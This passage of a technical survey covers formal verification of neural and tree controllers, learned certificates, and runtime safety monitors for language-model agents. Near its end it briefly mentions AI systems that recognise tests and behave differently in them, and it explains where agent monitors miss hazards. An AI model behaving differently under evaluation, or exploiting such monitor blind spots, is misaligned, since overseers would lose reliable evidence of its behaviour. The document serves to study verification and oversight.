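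*Taming Reachability Analysis of DNN-Controlled Systems via Abstraction-Based Training* (Tian, Zhi and colleagues, 2022) provides better evidence. Its method keeps the grid fixed throughout training, then computes reachable sets by splitting each set along the cell borders and running the network once per piece. The paper's tool, BBReach, succeeded on all 28 networks trained this way, which control seven systems with two to six variables. For ordinary networks of the same sizes, the tool Polar succeeded on 24 of 28, and Verisig 2.0 on 11 of the 14 it supports. In one B2 case, Polar and Verisig 2.0 both lost so much precision that they stopped before the system reached its goal, although simulations suggested that the network met the requirement.

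The size of the network hardly affects how long BBReach takes. For a cruise-control task, it took 15 seconds both for a network with 3 layers of 20 neurons and for one with 4 layers of 100. Verisig 2.0 took 113 seconds for the small network and 2,617 for the large one.

### Decision trees as cells

A decision tree with threshold tests is also constant on boxes, since each leaf assigns one action to a box of states. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018) used this property in an earlier method, VIPER, described in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*. They trained a network, then trained a tree to imitate it, and verified the tree. Engineers decide in advance only that the cells will be boxes, and the learning algorithm places the borders where the network's decisions change.

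For the cart-pole task, Bastani and colleagues proved that their tree is correct for the first 10 steps. In *VESPA*, König, Marton and colleagues (2026) show how little this proof covers. They trained trees with VIPER and with SYMPOL, a method that trains trees directly, and selected three of each with nearly perfect scores. All six passed the 10-step check, but none was proved correct for 200 steps, and one was proved correct for only 27. One of the VIPER trees fails before step 200 from 12 of 100 million sampled start states. A test with 1,000 runs would have roughly a 1 in 8,000 chance of finding such a failure.

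König and colleagues then used failed proofs to improve the SYMPOL trees. Their program, VESPA, follows boxes of states through the tree until one leaves the safe region, then traces that box back to an earlier time. Half of the new training runs start from such boxes, and the others start normally. The program verifies the retrained tree and repeats the process. To test whether the counterexamples help, the researchers also ran the loop with only normal start states.

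| | Before | With counterexamples | Without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole: verified steps, out of 200 | 63.8 | at least 92.7 | at least 85.2 |
| Cart-pole: average score, out of 500 | 496 | 423 | 477 |
| Mountain car: runs ending in a full proof | none | 53 of 60 | 46 of 60 |
| Mountain car: average score | 84 | 92 | 92 |

The counterexamples mainly saved time. On cart-pole, the loop reached about 85 verified steps after two rounds with them and after ten rounds without them. No cart-pole tree was verified for all 200 steps, and verification ran out of memory in 40 of the 48 runs with counterexamples.

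König and colleagues suspect that the cart-pole scores are lower because the new training runs ended at step 200, while the score covers 500 steps. The box-shaped cells are probably not the cause, because the same kind of tree had scored 496 before the loop began.

### Changing the action in single cells

Retraining can alter a controller everywhere, even where it was already safe. A newer method keeps the cells and changes only the actions in some of them. It relies on a design that *Differentiable Weightless Controllers* (Kresse and Lampert, 2025) introduced to save energy and computing time.

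The controller turns each sensor value into a row of bits by comparing it with fixed thresholds. With thresholds at −1, 0 and 1, the value 0.4 becomes 1, 1, 0. Two layers of lookup tables process these bits, and each table reads up to six bits and returns one bit. For each output, such as a motor command, the controller counts the 1s in a group of bits from the second layer and looks up the value for that count. Training uses approximate gradients to adjust the tables' entries and which bits each table reads.

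The finished controller is a Boolean circuit whose output is constant within each cell of the threshold grid. It uses no floating-point arithmetic between the thresholds and the final count, so the rounding errors that can invalidate proofs about ordinary networks do not arise there.

Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues (2026), in *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers*, repair such circuits with a program called ReachECO:

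1. Follow the boxes of reachable states forward until one of them might enter an unsafe state.
2. Look for a different action in that cell that avoids the danger. If there is none, for example because a car is already too fast to brake, go back one step and look for an action that keeps the system safe for one step longer.
3. Collect the requirements from all the failures, and let a solver choose one action per cell that satisfies them all, preferably close to the original action.
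4. Continue the forward analysis from the earliest step that the repair affects.

The program turns the repair into a small extra circuit that detects the changed cells and corrects the output there. The controller stays the same, bit for bit, in all other cells. Kresse and colleagues prove that the procedure always ends. It also finds a repair whenever some choice of actions passes the verifier's safety test, provided it tries every action and the solver has enough time. It never refines the cells, so if they are too coarse for any choice of actions to pass, it returns "unknown".

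In the first experiment, five controllers follow another vehicle and must not hit it. Before the repair, between 12 and 33 percent of simulated runs ended in a collision. ReachECO took about 2 seconds per controller when it was given the states from which a collision is unavoidable, and 19 seconds when it had to find those states with full braking as the only alternative action. It proved all the repaired controllers safe for unlimited time.

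With that knowledge, the repair changed about 8 percent of the controller's outputs, while retraining the same circuits until they passed changed 97 percent. The average reward rose from 2,434 to 3,861 because collisions had carried a heavy penalty.

The second experiment is the spacecraft docking problem, which no tool in the annual competition had solved for the full set of start states. ReachECO proved that three controllers stay safe until docking from an even larger set of start states, taking 15 to 65 minutes for each proof. Out of roughly 700 million cells, it changed none in one controller, 5 in another and 3,309 in the third. These were new controllers, so the competition's own network remains unverified.

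In the third experiment, a car steers around two obstacles. The original controller was safe in 1,000 simulated runs, but the analysis found a possible violation after three steps. ReachECO changed 39 of 40,000 cells, and the proof succeeded. Simulated runs almost never reach some of these cells. Kresse and colleagues cannot tell whether the original actions there were dangerous or only looked dangerous because of the over-approximation, so some of the repairs may have changed harmless behaviour just to make the proof succeed.

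### How much performance the cells cost

The table compares the rewards of controllers that are constant on cells with those of ordinary networks. HalfCheetah and Humanoid are simulated running robots.

| Task | Inputs | Constant on cells | Ordinary network | Closed-loop proof for the cell-based controller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain car, 2 × 16 neurons | 2 | −112 | −116 | yes |
| B2, 2 × 20 neurons | 2 | −29 | −26 | yes |
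| Cart-pole | 4 | 500 | 500 | yes |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 2.99 to 3.07 | 3.10 | yes |
| HalfCheetah | 17 | 7,500 | 11,500 | no |
| Humanoid | 376 | 6,100 | 6,200 | no |

On the small tasks, any loss in performance is small. Equal scores on cart-pole are weak evidence of this, because 500 is the maximum score. In the ten comparisons by Jin and colleagues, the cell-based controller did worse than the ordinary networks only in the two for B2, where the ordinary networks sometimes missed the target in simulation.

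The circuits do perform worse on HalfCheetah, where the robot learns to run, but more slowly. Kresse and Lampert raised its reward to more than 10,300 by using 16 times as many lookup tables per layer and 255 thresholds per input instead of 63. They suspect that the smaller circuit had too little capacity. Coarse inputs also contributed, since finer thresholds alone improved the result. With the main training algorithm, the circuits matched ordinary networks on the other four robots tested. With another algorithm, PPO, the reward for a walking robot fell from 2,400 to 1,300, while that for a four-legged one rose from 700 to 1,600.

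Coarse cells can also make a controller less sensitive to errors in the state. When Jin and colleagues added small random errors to the state, their controllers lost reward more slowly than ordinary networks, because a slightly wrong state often lies in the same cell as the true one. The proof does not cover this measured effect. Near the border of a cell, even a tiny error can make the controller take the neighbouring cell's action.

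### More variables and the model of the environment

Here too, grids grow quickly with the number of variables. For HalfCheetah, going from 63 to 255 thresholds multiplies the number of cells by roughly 20 billion. Training can handle this because it never has to list the cells. A verifier needs only the cells that the system can reach, but even these can become too many. Tian and colleagues merge neighbouring boxes after every step because the number of boxes otherwise grows rapidly, and they warn that it may still explode in the worst case.

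The closed-loop proofs in these studies cover only systems with at most six variables. The good results on Humanoid therefore show that a controller with cells can handle a complex robot, but not that anyone can verify the controller on that robot. Kresse and colleagues call higher-dimensional systems the most important challenge for future work.

All of these proofs also require equations for the motion of the system. In the model for the car-following task, the other vehicle keeps a constant speed and the controlled car can brake at 100 metres per second squared, about ten times the acceleration of gravity. At a closing speed of 20 metres per second, it can stop within 2 metres. A car that brakes at a more realistic 8 metres per second squared needs 25 metres. With 5 metres left, full braking prevents a crash in the model, but a real car would crash.

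## Abstractions proposed by a learner and checked by a solver

For the controllers trained on cells, people usually chose the grid or the thresholds in advance. A learner can choose the abstraction instead, even though training offers no guarantee of a correct result, as long as a separate program checks the choice before anyone relies on it. The two programs work in a loop:

1. The learner proposes an abstraction that fits a finite set of sample states.
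2. A solver searches the whole region of interest for a state where the proposal breaks the condition that would make it valid.
3. If there is no such state, the proposal is proved valid. Otherwise the solver returns the state as a counterexample, the learner adds it to the samples, and the loop starts again.

Researchers call the method in which a learner proposes abstractions and a solver checks them counterexample-guided inductive synthesis. The proof is sound as long as the solver and the condition it checks are correct, so a bad learner wastes time but cannot cause a false proof. A counterexample here is a single state showing that the proposed abstraction is not yet valid. In CEGAR, by contrast, every abstraction is valid by construction, and a spurious counterexample is a path showing that the abstraction is too coarse.

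### A small network in place of the equations

Abate, Edwards and Giacobbe (2023), in *Neural Abstractions*, use the loop to simplify a system's equations of motion. Some reachable-set tools are efficient only if the rates of change are linear in the state. A ReLU network is linear on each of finitely many regions, so the learner trains a small network N to approximate the true rates of change f. The solver must then prove that

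‖f(x) − N(x)‖ ≤ ε − δ for every state x in the region of interest,

where δ limits the disturbances already present in the model and ε is the permitted error. The simplified model is dx/dt = N(x) + d, where d can be any disturbance of size at most ε. It is an over-approximation, because the real rate of change differs from f(x) by at most δ, and f(x) differs from N(x) by at most ε − δ. The term d covers both differences.

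One of their test problems is a water tank whose level x follows dx/dt = 1.5 − √x. It starts almost empty, with x at most 0.01, and the level must stay below 2 for 2 time units. Suppose the learner has samples at x = 0, 1 and 4 and proposes

N(x) = 1.5 − ReLU(x) + ⅔ ReLU(x − 1),

which is exact at all three. If the permitted error is 1/8 and there are no other disturbances, the solver can return x = 1/4, where the error is 1/4. With this extra sample, the learner might replace 1.5 by 1.375. The error is then at most 1/8 everywhere from 0 to 4, and the solver accepts the proposal.

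In the simplified model, the level after 2 time units is at most 1.39, compared with about 1.30 in the real tank, so the proof succeeds. The simplified level can reach the unsafe value of 2 after 4.4 time units, while the real level takes 5.7. A proof for 5 time units would therefore fail unless the simplified model had a smaller error. The real tank does become unsafe after 5.7 time units, but the proof covers only the first 2.

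Abate and colleagues compared their method with Flow*, an established tool that works on the original equations. The last column shows how much of the total time the solver spent checking proposals.

| Model | Variables | Flow* | Neural abstraction | Checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jet engine | 2 | proved, 1.3 s | proved, 215 s | 194 s |
| Steam governor | 3 | proved, 62 s | proved, 219 s | 177 s |
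| Nested exponential | 2 | no proof, 1,034 s | proved, 308 s | 278 s |
| Water tank | 1 | no result | proved, 49 s | under 0.01 s |
| Square-root model | 2 | no result | proved, 19 s | 0.5 s |
| Cube-root model | 2 | no result | proved, 59 s | 15 s |

Flow* needs derivatives, and the last three models each have a point where the derivative is infinite. The neural method needs only the error condition, but it was much slower than Flow* on the two models that both tools could handle.

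Training places the borders between regions well. The usual alternative for the jet engine divides the state space into equal triangles. With 8 triangles, the guaranteed error is 1.33, whereas networks with about 9 regions achieved 0.11 on average. But training can fail, and for the nested exponential, only half of the runs with the smallest network reached an error of 0.5 within five minutes.

People still choose the network's size, the permitted error and the region of interest. They also choose the kind of network. *On the Trade-off Between Efficiency and Precision of Neural Abstraction* (2023) adds two options: networks with a constant rate of change in each region, and smooth networks that create no regions. In *Certified Approximate Reachability (CARe)*, Solanki, Vertovec and colleagues (2025) apply the same loop to networks that represent reachable sets directly.

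### Learning the invariant itself

A learner can also propose the inductive invariant. A barrier certificate is a function B that gives each state a number, together with a threshold c. If f(x) now denotes the state that follows x in the closed loop, the conditions are:

- B(x) ≤ c for every start state x;
- B(x) > c for every unsafe state x;
- if B(x) ≤ c, then B(f(x)) ≤ c.

The states with B(x) ≤ c therefore form an inductive invariant that excludes the unsafe states, and "B(x) ≤ c" is the only predicate the proof needs. On the track, B(x) = x with c = 7 meets all three conditions. With c = 8, the third condition fails because 8 steps to 9.

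*Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* (Alavi, Zamani and Jafarpour, 2026) uses a more flexible version that looks at K consecutive states. The first K states of every run must satisfy B(x) ≤ c, and whenever K states in a row satisfy it, the next one must too. With K = 2, the threshold c = 8 also works on the track. No position steps to 8, so the second of two consecutive states below 9 is at most 7, and the vehicle then stays at 7 or below. The predicate "x ≥ 9" is therefore sufficient with K = 2, although it failed on its own in ordinary predicate abstraction.

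When time is continuous, the third condition concerns the direction of motion at the border of the set. *Efficient Verification and Falsification of ReLU Neural Barrier Certificates* (Ren, Xue and colleagues, 2025) gives an exact test for ReLU networks, which checks that the motion does not point out of the set in any linear region that the border crosses. Because the test is exact, it can also refute a certificate, whereas a test based on loose bounds may be inconclusive. Refuting a certificate does not show that the system is unsafe, since another function might prove it safe.

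A related object, the control barrier function, guarantees that some available action keeps the state inside the set, but not that a particular controller chooses that action. Engineers therefore often add a filter that overrides unsafe actions. Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues (*Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation*, 2025) check control barrier functions represented by neural networks. They compute linear bounds on the network and its gradient, and split regions where the bounds are inconclusive. For one network with two layers of 64 neurons, this took 1.7 seconds, while the SMT solver dReal took 635 seconds. They also verified a network with layers of 128, 256 and 128 neurons in 145 seconds, on which dReal ran out of time. The hardest problem used a network with only two layers of 64 neurons, but required 36 minutes and about three million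 regions.

*Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems* (2026) combines the learner and the checker. Its training loss uses zonotopes to cover all the states in question, so a loss of zero is a proof and no separate solver is needed.

### Thousands of variables, with an extra assumption

Alavi and colleagues handle far larger systems by assuming that the system is monotone, meaning that raising any state variable never lowers a later one. In a traffic network, for example, having more cars now never leads to fewer cars later. They also require that an unsafe state stays unsafe when any variable increases.

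The learner proposes a network B that is monotone by design, for instance because its weights are never negative. For a box of states with lowest corner p and highest corner q, the third condition then needs only one check, that B(f(q)) ≤ c if B(p) ≤ c. If any state x in the box has B(x) ≤ c, then B(p) ≤ c because p lies below x, so the check gives B(f(q)) ≤ c. Since x lies below q, B(f(x)) ≤ B(f(q)) ≤ c. A simulator can supply f(q), so the method does not need the equations.

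| System | Variables | Simulator queries | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interacting populations | 2 | 9 | 5 s |
| Interacting populations | 100 | 107 | 10 s |
| Ribosome flow | 500 | 8,001 | 3,712 s |
| Motorway traffic | 1,000 | 151,001 | 542 s |
| Oscillators on a power grid | 13,659 | 13,666 | 787 s |

An earlier counterexample-guided method took 48 seconds for two interacting populations and found no certificate for three within 12 hours.

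Monotonicity is a modelling assumption, since the simulator queries cannot confirm it. The assumption excludes many control problems. For instance, a car can leave its lane on either side, so moving further right can make an unsafe state safe. Alavi and colleagues point out that any system can be embedded in a larger monotone one, but the systems in their experiments were already monotone.

### Has the burden only moved?

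Marzari and colleagues object that methods based on learned certificates "shift rather than eliminate the verification burden". The certificate is another neural network, and checking it can be as hard as checking the controller. For neural abstractions, the solver's checks took between 81 and 90 percent of the total time on the three slowest models, which supports this objection.

Checking a certificate can be much easier than bounding a whole run, because it covers only one step from every state in a set, so errors do not build up. For the vehicle that halves its distance from the centre of its lane at every step, interval analysis produced a huge overestimate within ten steps. The same crude analysis can prove that "at most 1 metre from the centre" is an invariant if the range [−1, 1] is split once, at 0. For a position x in [0, 1], the correction lies in [0, 0.5], so the next position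 lies in [−0.5, 1]. The other half is symmetrical, so a vehicle that starts within 1 metre of the centre stays there forever.

The learner can also look for a certificate that is easy to check, as the monotone networks show. Abate (2025), in *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems*, presents certificates as a way to avoid the huge number of states in finite abstractions, but says the difficulty moves to constructing them. If the loop finds no certificate, the engineer still doesn't know whether the system is safe. The reply is therefore convincing for systems with few variables or a helpful structure such as monotonicity, but these results give little reason to expect an easy check for large systems without such structure.

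### Rules written by language models

The learner can also be a language model. In *Cost-Driven Synthesis of Sound Abstract Interpreters*, Gu, Singh and Singh (2025) asked GPT-5, GPT-4o, Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Opus 4 to write abstract transformers, mostly for the DeepPoly domain. These are the rules for passing sets of values through a network. The language model writes a rule as a short program, and a second model repairs errors in the code. A checker built on the SMT solver Z3 then proves the rule sound for every possible range of inputs or returns a counterexample. If the rule fails, the next prompt includes the counterexample and a score that measures how far true values fall outside the bounds.

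One task was to bound the HardSigmoid function, which is 0 up to x = −3, rises in a straight line to 1 at x = 3, and stays there. For input ranges that contain both bends, Llama proposed a single line as both the lower and the upper bound. On [−4, 4], this line fails as an upper bound because it gives 0.875 at x = 3, where the true value is 1. A verifier that used this rule could declare an unsafe network safe. Another candidate gave correct bounds on [−4, 4], with (x + 3)/7 as the lower bound and (x + 4)/7 as the upper. But on [−4, 2], its upper bound at x = 1.5 was −5/18, below the true value of 3/4.

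GPT-5 found a sound rule for HardSigmoid without any counterexamples, GPT-4o needed several rounds, and the other two models needed many more. When Gu and colleagues removed the score, most of Llama's rules were unsound. When they also removed the repair step, many were not valid programs. They report the best of several runs, so their results don't show how often the method fails. They prove that the loop ends if every round improves the score by a fixed amount, but a language model isn't guaranteed to do that. GPT-5's rules were as precise as hand-written ones wherever those existed for comparison.

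Z3 cannot handle the smooth functions GELU, ELU and sigmoid, so the researchers checked those rules by hand instead of with the solver, and the rule they describe for GELU is wrong. It uses GELU's values at the two ends of the input range as the lower and upper bounds, which is correct only for a function that never decreases. GELU falls from about −0.004 at −3 to about −0.17 at −0.75, so for that input range the lower bound is above the upper one. If the program follows this description, the robustness results for GELU networks are not proofs.

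Predicates proposed by a language model would not need a separate soundness check, because a poor choice can only make the proof slow or unsuccessful. But an invariant it proposed would have to satisfy the same three conditions as a barrier certificate.

### Learned abstractions that nobody certifies

Some methods use a learned abstraction without checking the abstraction itself. *Verification-Guided Falsification for Safe RL via Explainable Abstraction and Risk-Aware Exploration* (Le, Shefin and colleagues, 2025) starts from recorded runs of a policy. The CAPS method groups similar states into clusters and draws a graph of the moves between them, which also helps people understand the policy. The researchers estimate the probability of each move from the recordings. The model checker Storm then tests the graph against requirements such as "the probability of reaching an unsafe state within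 100 steps is at most 1 percent".

The graph contains only moves that occurred in the recordings, so it is not an over-approximation. Le and colleagues therefore warn that a policy may be unsafe even if Storm finds no violation. A violation in the graph does not always prove that the policy is unsafe, though they treat it as certain proof. A cluster can join moves from different runs into a spurious path, as the block {5,…,8} did on the track, so an engineer would have to replay the path with the real policy to check whether the violation is real.

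The researchers look for violations missing from the graph by running the policy from states where the estimated risk is high or the recordings are sparse. On two navigation tasks and a simulation of insulin dosing, this search found more violations than searches guided by uncertainty alone or by random variation. The researchers also give a statistical bound on how likely the search is to miss violations. Rare failures remain possible under this bound, whereas a certified abstraction would rule them out within its model. The violations found by the search do not depend on the clusters, because the policy actually reached an unsafe state in the simulator.

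## Language-model agents: predicates taken from rule books

A language-model agent is a program that leaves its decisions to a large language model. The model reads the task and a record of everything that has happened so far, then writes the next action, such as a command to a household robot or a search in a mailbox. The program carries out the action, adds the result to the record and calls the model again. The agent and its environment form a closed loop, like the vehicle and its track, but the proof methods for smaller controllers do not apply directly.

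In policy predicate abstraction, Vinzent and colleagues used a solver to find out whether one block of states leads to another. They gave it a list of operators, a formula for the effect of each, and constraints for the neurons of the policy. None of this is available for a language-model agent. Its actions are free text, so there is no complete list of them, and nobody has written equations for how actions change a kitchen or a mailbox. A large language model also has billions of weights, far too many for exact analysis. The state is hard to handle too, because the model's choice can depend on any word in its text. With a vocabulary of 100,000 word pieces, there are 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ different texts of 1,000 pieces.

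*ProbGuard* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025; revised 2026) keeps the predicates but replaces the solver with recordings of the agent at work. The program estimates how likely the agent is to break a safety rule later in the same run, and warns the agent if the risk is too high.

### From a safety rule to a Markov chain

An expert states which condition is unsafe, and the program takes the elementary conditions in that statement as its predicates. The rule "never run the microwave with a fork inside" contains two predicates, "a fork is in the microwave" and "the microwave is on". Each can be true or false, so there are four abstract states, one of which is unsafe. The abstraction omits everything else about the kitchen and everything the agent has read or written.

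The researchers then run the agent many times, note the abstract state after every step, and count how often each transition occurs. In this example, the agent went from "fork outside, microwave off" to "fork outside, microwave on" in 31 of 184 cases, so that transition gets a probability of about 0.17. The result is a Markov chain, a random process in which the next state depends only on the current one.

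The household rules come from SafeAgentBench, a safety benchmark for robots that follow instructions. For driving, Wang and colleagues used LawBreaker, an earlier formal version of traffic laws. One of its rules requires a car to slow to below 0.5 km/h within two time steps when the light is yellow and a stop line is close ahead. The predicates from this rule cover the colour of the light, the distance to the line and the speed. Rules with a deadline also need a counter for the time left. For example, a car breaks one rule if the light is green and the way is clear but it does not start moving within 100 control cycles, or 10 seconds.

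The cut at 0.5 km/h therefore comes from the rule. In the CEGAR loop for planning policies, many cuts came from states where the network chose different actions.

### The stove example

In another household example, a robot plans to leave the kitchen while the stove is on. The chain gives a probability of 0.86 that the robot will keep to the safety rule from here on, which is below the required 0.9. The program therefore adds an alert to the text the language model reads, naming the rule, the current abstract state and the transition that makes a violation likely. The model can then revise its plan to turn off the stove first, but the program does not force it to.

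Some invented counts show how a chain can produce such a figure. Suppose the recordings contain 100 steps that begin with the robot in the kitchen and the stove on. In 50 of them nothing relevant changed, in 43 the robot turned the stove off, and in 7 it left. If turning off the stove ends the danger, the probability p of staying safe satisfies

p = 0.50 p + 0.43,

which gives p = 0.86. The figure rests on only 50 cases in which the robot did one thing or the other. A standard 95 percent confidence interval for p runs from about 0.74 to 0.93, so these data would not settle whether the robot meets the threshold of 0.9.

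Plain counting gives a transition that never occurred in the recordings a probability of 0. For household tasks, Wang and colleagues therefore add 1 to the count of every possible transition. If the robot had turned off the stove 50 times and never left, the estimated risk would be 1/52, or about 2 percent.

### Warnings, false alarms and finished tasks

The household agent used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. The monitor reduced unsafe behaviour by up to 65.37 percent. It preserved up to 80.4 percent of the baseline task completion, as the agent completed 59.38 percent of its tasks without the monitor and 47.74 percent with it.

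The simulated driving tests used Apollo, a driving system that combines neural networks with hand-written control logic, rather than a language model. The monitor works the same way for any controller because it receives only the abstract states. In these tests, it warned of violations up to 15.84 seconds ahead with no false alarms. Stricter thresholds raised the maximum to 38.66 seconds but made false alarms common.

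| Required probability of staying safe | Predicted risk that triggers a warning | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | over 70% | none |
| 0.5 | over 50% | 75% |
| 0.7 | over 30% | 100% |

One scenario, a left turn across oncoming traffic, suggests a reason. When the way ahead is clear, the chain's estimated collision risk is 47.15 percent if the car is almost stationary and 41.58 percent if it is moving. The risk is 56.78 percent if the car is moving and an oncoming vehicle has the right of way. A required probability of 0.7 triggers a warning in all three situations, and 0.3 triggers none. The predicates evidently don't separate dangerous situations from harmless ones very well. Collisions typically happened when two oncoming vehicles came one after the other, so a predicate about a second vehicle might help.

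Wang and colleagues did not test this or any other change to the predicates, so how much their results depend on the predicates is unknown. Vinzent and colleagues had measured this dependence directly for planning policies. Wang and colleagues measured only how the number of abstract states affects the time per decision, which was 13 milliseconds with 8 states and 29 with 16. They leave the automatic discovery of predicates to future work.

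*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviews 38 studies and grades the evidence for nine main claims. Seven of them, including the claim about warnings given 15.84 seconds ahead, received the lowest of four grades, which means that further studies would probably find a substantially different figure.

### How the estimate differs from a proof

Like other learned controllers, a language-model agent has no guards to read, so the property is the main source of predicates. On the track, the property supplies only "x ≥ 9". The resulting abstraction has a transition from {0,…,8} to {9, 10}, so it does not prove the property. A chain learned by counting transitions in recorded runs would not contain this transition, because every run stops at 7, and it would put the risk at 0. If a gust then pushed the vehicle to 8, the monitor would still report a risk of 0, one step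 before the vehicle enters the unsafe zone.

The chain contains only the recorded behaviour and whatever the added counts allow, so it is not an over-approximation. If a predicate is missing, the chain still returns a probability, whereas a proof would fail.

That probability is an average over the merged states. Suppose half of the recorded stove cases came from tasks such as cooking a stew, in which the robot left the kitchen with the stove on 28 percent of the time. In the other half, it always turned off the stove first. No predicate records the task, so the chain gives a risk of 14 percent for both. A sound method with the same predicates would give an interval from 0 to 28 percent, like the interval for the bend that might be dry or icy. In a household that cooks stew every day, the true risk is 28 percent, which is twice the chain's estimate but within the interval.

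Wang and colleagues prove that, with enough recorded runs, the computed probability is within ε of the true one with probability at least 1 − δ. The "true" probability here is that of a Markov chain over the same abstract states, under the same mix of tasks as in the recordings. They acknowledge that this guarantee does not cover an inadequate abstraction. The guarantee also describes the agent as recorded before deployment, although each alert changes the text on which the agent's next decision depends.

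The number of runs required can be enormous, because a small error in an estimated transition probability can produce a large error in the computed risk. Suppose a car stays in its current abstract state with probability 0.998 per control cycle and moves to a safe or an unsafe final state with probability 0.001 each. The risk of ending in the unsafe state is 0.5. If the unsafe transition is instead estimated at 0.002, the computed risk rises to two thirds, so an error of 0.001 in the estimate becomes an error of 0.17 in the risk. The amount of data needed grows with the square of a factor that measures this amplification, which is between 10 million and 100 million in the driving domain.

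For driving, Wang and colleagues therefore settled for a narrower guarantee and returned to plain counting. They also deliberately recorded only 30 runs per scenario, fewer than their bounds require. An event that happens in 5 percent of runs has a 21 percent chance of being absent from all 30, and the chain would then give it zero probability. The statistical guarantee, which Dantas and colleagues count among the strengths of this kind of monitoring, does not apply to the chains in the driving experiments.

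The rule book supplies both the predicates and the definition of "unsafe", so a hazard it leaves out is missing from both. If a dish towel lies on the burner, the predicates for the stove rule have the same values as they would without it, and a fire does not count as unsafe because no rule mentions fire. More recordings would not reveal the hazard, because the program discards the information about the towel before it starts counting.

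### Other ways to obtain the predicates

*Runtime Compliance Verification for AI Agents* (2026) uses the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, as the rule book for checking agents such as customer-service assistants. It first turns the agent's messages and tool calls into a sequence of typed events, each with a category of personal data and a purpose. The legal check covers only these events, so it cannot detect the misuse of any data that the first step failed to recognise.

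In a simulator, the program can look up whether the microwave is on, but to tell whether a message contains personal data it has to rely on a detector that is sometimes wrong. In *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents*, Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues (2026) compute an upper bound on the probability of a violation. The bound holds however the detectors' errors are correlated.

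A learning program can make part of the choice. *AutoSpec* (2026) describes one that learns safety rules from recorded sessions. A person only has to say whether each session's outcome was undesirable. The program builds its rules by combining predicates from a fixed library of 16 to 24 per domain, a division of labour that resembles the one in Graf and Saidi's method. If every predicate in the library has the same value for a harmless action and a harmful one, no rule built from those predicates can distinguish them.

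In *ATLAS* (2026), a language model proposes the abstraction by sorting an agent's actions and observations into categories, and a second step learns a Markov chain over those categories. The test cases were agents that probe computer systems for security weaknesses. The paper also mentions Koohestani and colleagues, who take their predicates from decision trees built on agent logs. *SafetyDrift* (2026) treats the agent as a black box and models only what its visible actions mean for safety.

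The method in *Automata from Agent Traces* (2026) needs no predicates. It builds a graph of which steps directly followed which in recorded runs. If one run contained the steps A, B, C and another D, B, E, the graph also allows A, B, E. It therefore over-approximates the recorded runs, but it omits any pair of steps that never occurred one directly after the other, even if the agent is capable of that sequence. The graphs take milliseconds to build and help predict failures, a more modest aim than ruling them out.

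### Proofs about plans, workflows and code

Some researchers prove properties of an object that the agent produces or works inside, instead of modelling the agent's behaviour. Dantas and colleagues describe methods for doing this with plans, workflows and programs.

A plan is a finite list of steps, so a model checker can examine it before the agent carries it out. In one method, a language model translates the plan into a small graph of states and the safety requirement into a logical formula, and the model checker tests whether the graph satisfies the formula. With GPT-5, the method classified plans as conforming or not with an F1 score of 96.3 percent, a measure that reflects both missed cases and false alarms. But nobody proved that the graphs represent the plans correctly. If a plan tells the robot to fetch salt from the pantry while the stove is on, and the translation omits that the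 pantry is outside the kitchen, the model checker can approve the plan even though it breaks a rule against leaving the stove unattended.

Errors of this kind can be frequent. On a benchmark for translating task descriptions into PDDL, a standard language for planning problems, 96.1 percent of GPT-4o's translations were valid PDDL, but only 24.8 percent had the right meaning. The best specially trained model reached 34.2 percent. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models may do better. The verified systems in the survey also handle only short plans, of 5 to 30 actions.

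A workflow is the program that surrounds the language model and, for example, routes payments through an approval step. AgentProof, one of the tools in the survey, extracts a graph of the workflow from the code and can check a graph of up to 5,000 nodes in less than a second. Of 18 workflows, 27 percent had structural defects and 55 percent violated a requirement for human approval. The method works only if developers define the workflow in advance, but many agents choose their steps as they run.

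AgentVerify, another of these tools, assumes that the language model may give any answer. This over-approximates the model and needs neither recordings nor access to the weights. Like ordinary predicate abstraction, it covers every possible policy, so a proof can establish only what the surrounding program enforces. For example, it can show that no payment skips the approval step, but not that the model requests sensible payments. However, the proof remains valid if the developers replace the model.

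The strongest guarantees are for code that an agent writes. In Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, the language model writes a program together with a precondition on its inputs, a postcondition on its results, and an invariant for each loop. The verifier accepts the program only if it can prove that every permitted input leads to a permitted result. A loop invariant is an inductive invariant for the steps of the loop, so the language model plays the same role as the learner that proposes barrier certificates. The DafnyPro system found correct proofs for 86 percent of the problems on a standard benchmark, 16 percentage points more than the best earlier result.

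These proofs are possible because each step of a program has an exactly defined effect, which is not true of actions in a kitchen. They cover the program but not the agent's decision to run it, and what they establish depends on the postcondition. For example, if an agent is writing a program to delete files older than 30 days, and the postcondition is that every remaining file is at most 30 days old, a program that deletes all the files satisfies it.

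VeriGuard, a system from Google, uses such a proof to constrain the agent itself. It writes a safety policy as a program, verifies the program in advance, and runs it to check the agent's actions. The proof covers the small program rather than the language model, but someone still has to decide which facts about an action the program examines.

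## Proposals to prove general AI systems safe

VeriGuard, AgentVerify and the Dafny tools prove properties of the code around a language model or of code it writes. Some researchers want guarantees about what a highly capable AI system will do to the world. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, gave these proposals a common name, guaranteed safe AI, and a common structure with three parts:

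- a world model, which describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect the world;
- a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects;
- a verifier, which proves that the system meets the specification relative to the world model, or bounds the probability that it does not.

The paper's 17 authors include Clark Barrett, who worked on Reluplex, and Alessandro Abate, who worked on neural abstractions. They argue that testing cannot give enough assurance for very capable systems, because it relies on the assumption that test inputs resemble those in use. A system that recognises tests and behaves differently in them would violate this assumption.

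On the track, the world model is the rule for how the vehicle moves, and the specification is the unsafe zone. Without a world model, a verifier can relate only inputs to outputs, as in the ten properties of the collision-avoidance networks. The specification can refer only to what the world model describes, so if the model has no variable for smoke, the specification can't include a rule about smoke. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore require the world model to cover every future effect that matters to the specification, and to over-approximate these effects where feasible.

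### Who would write the world model

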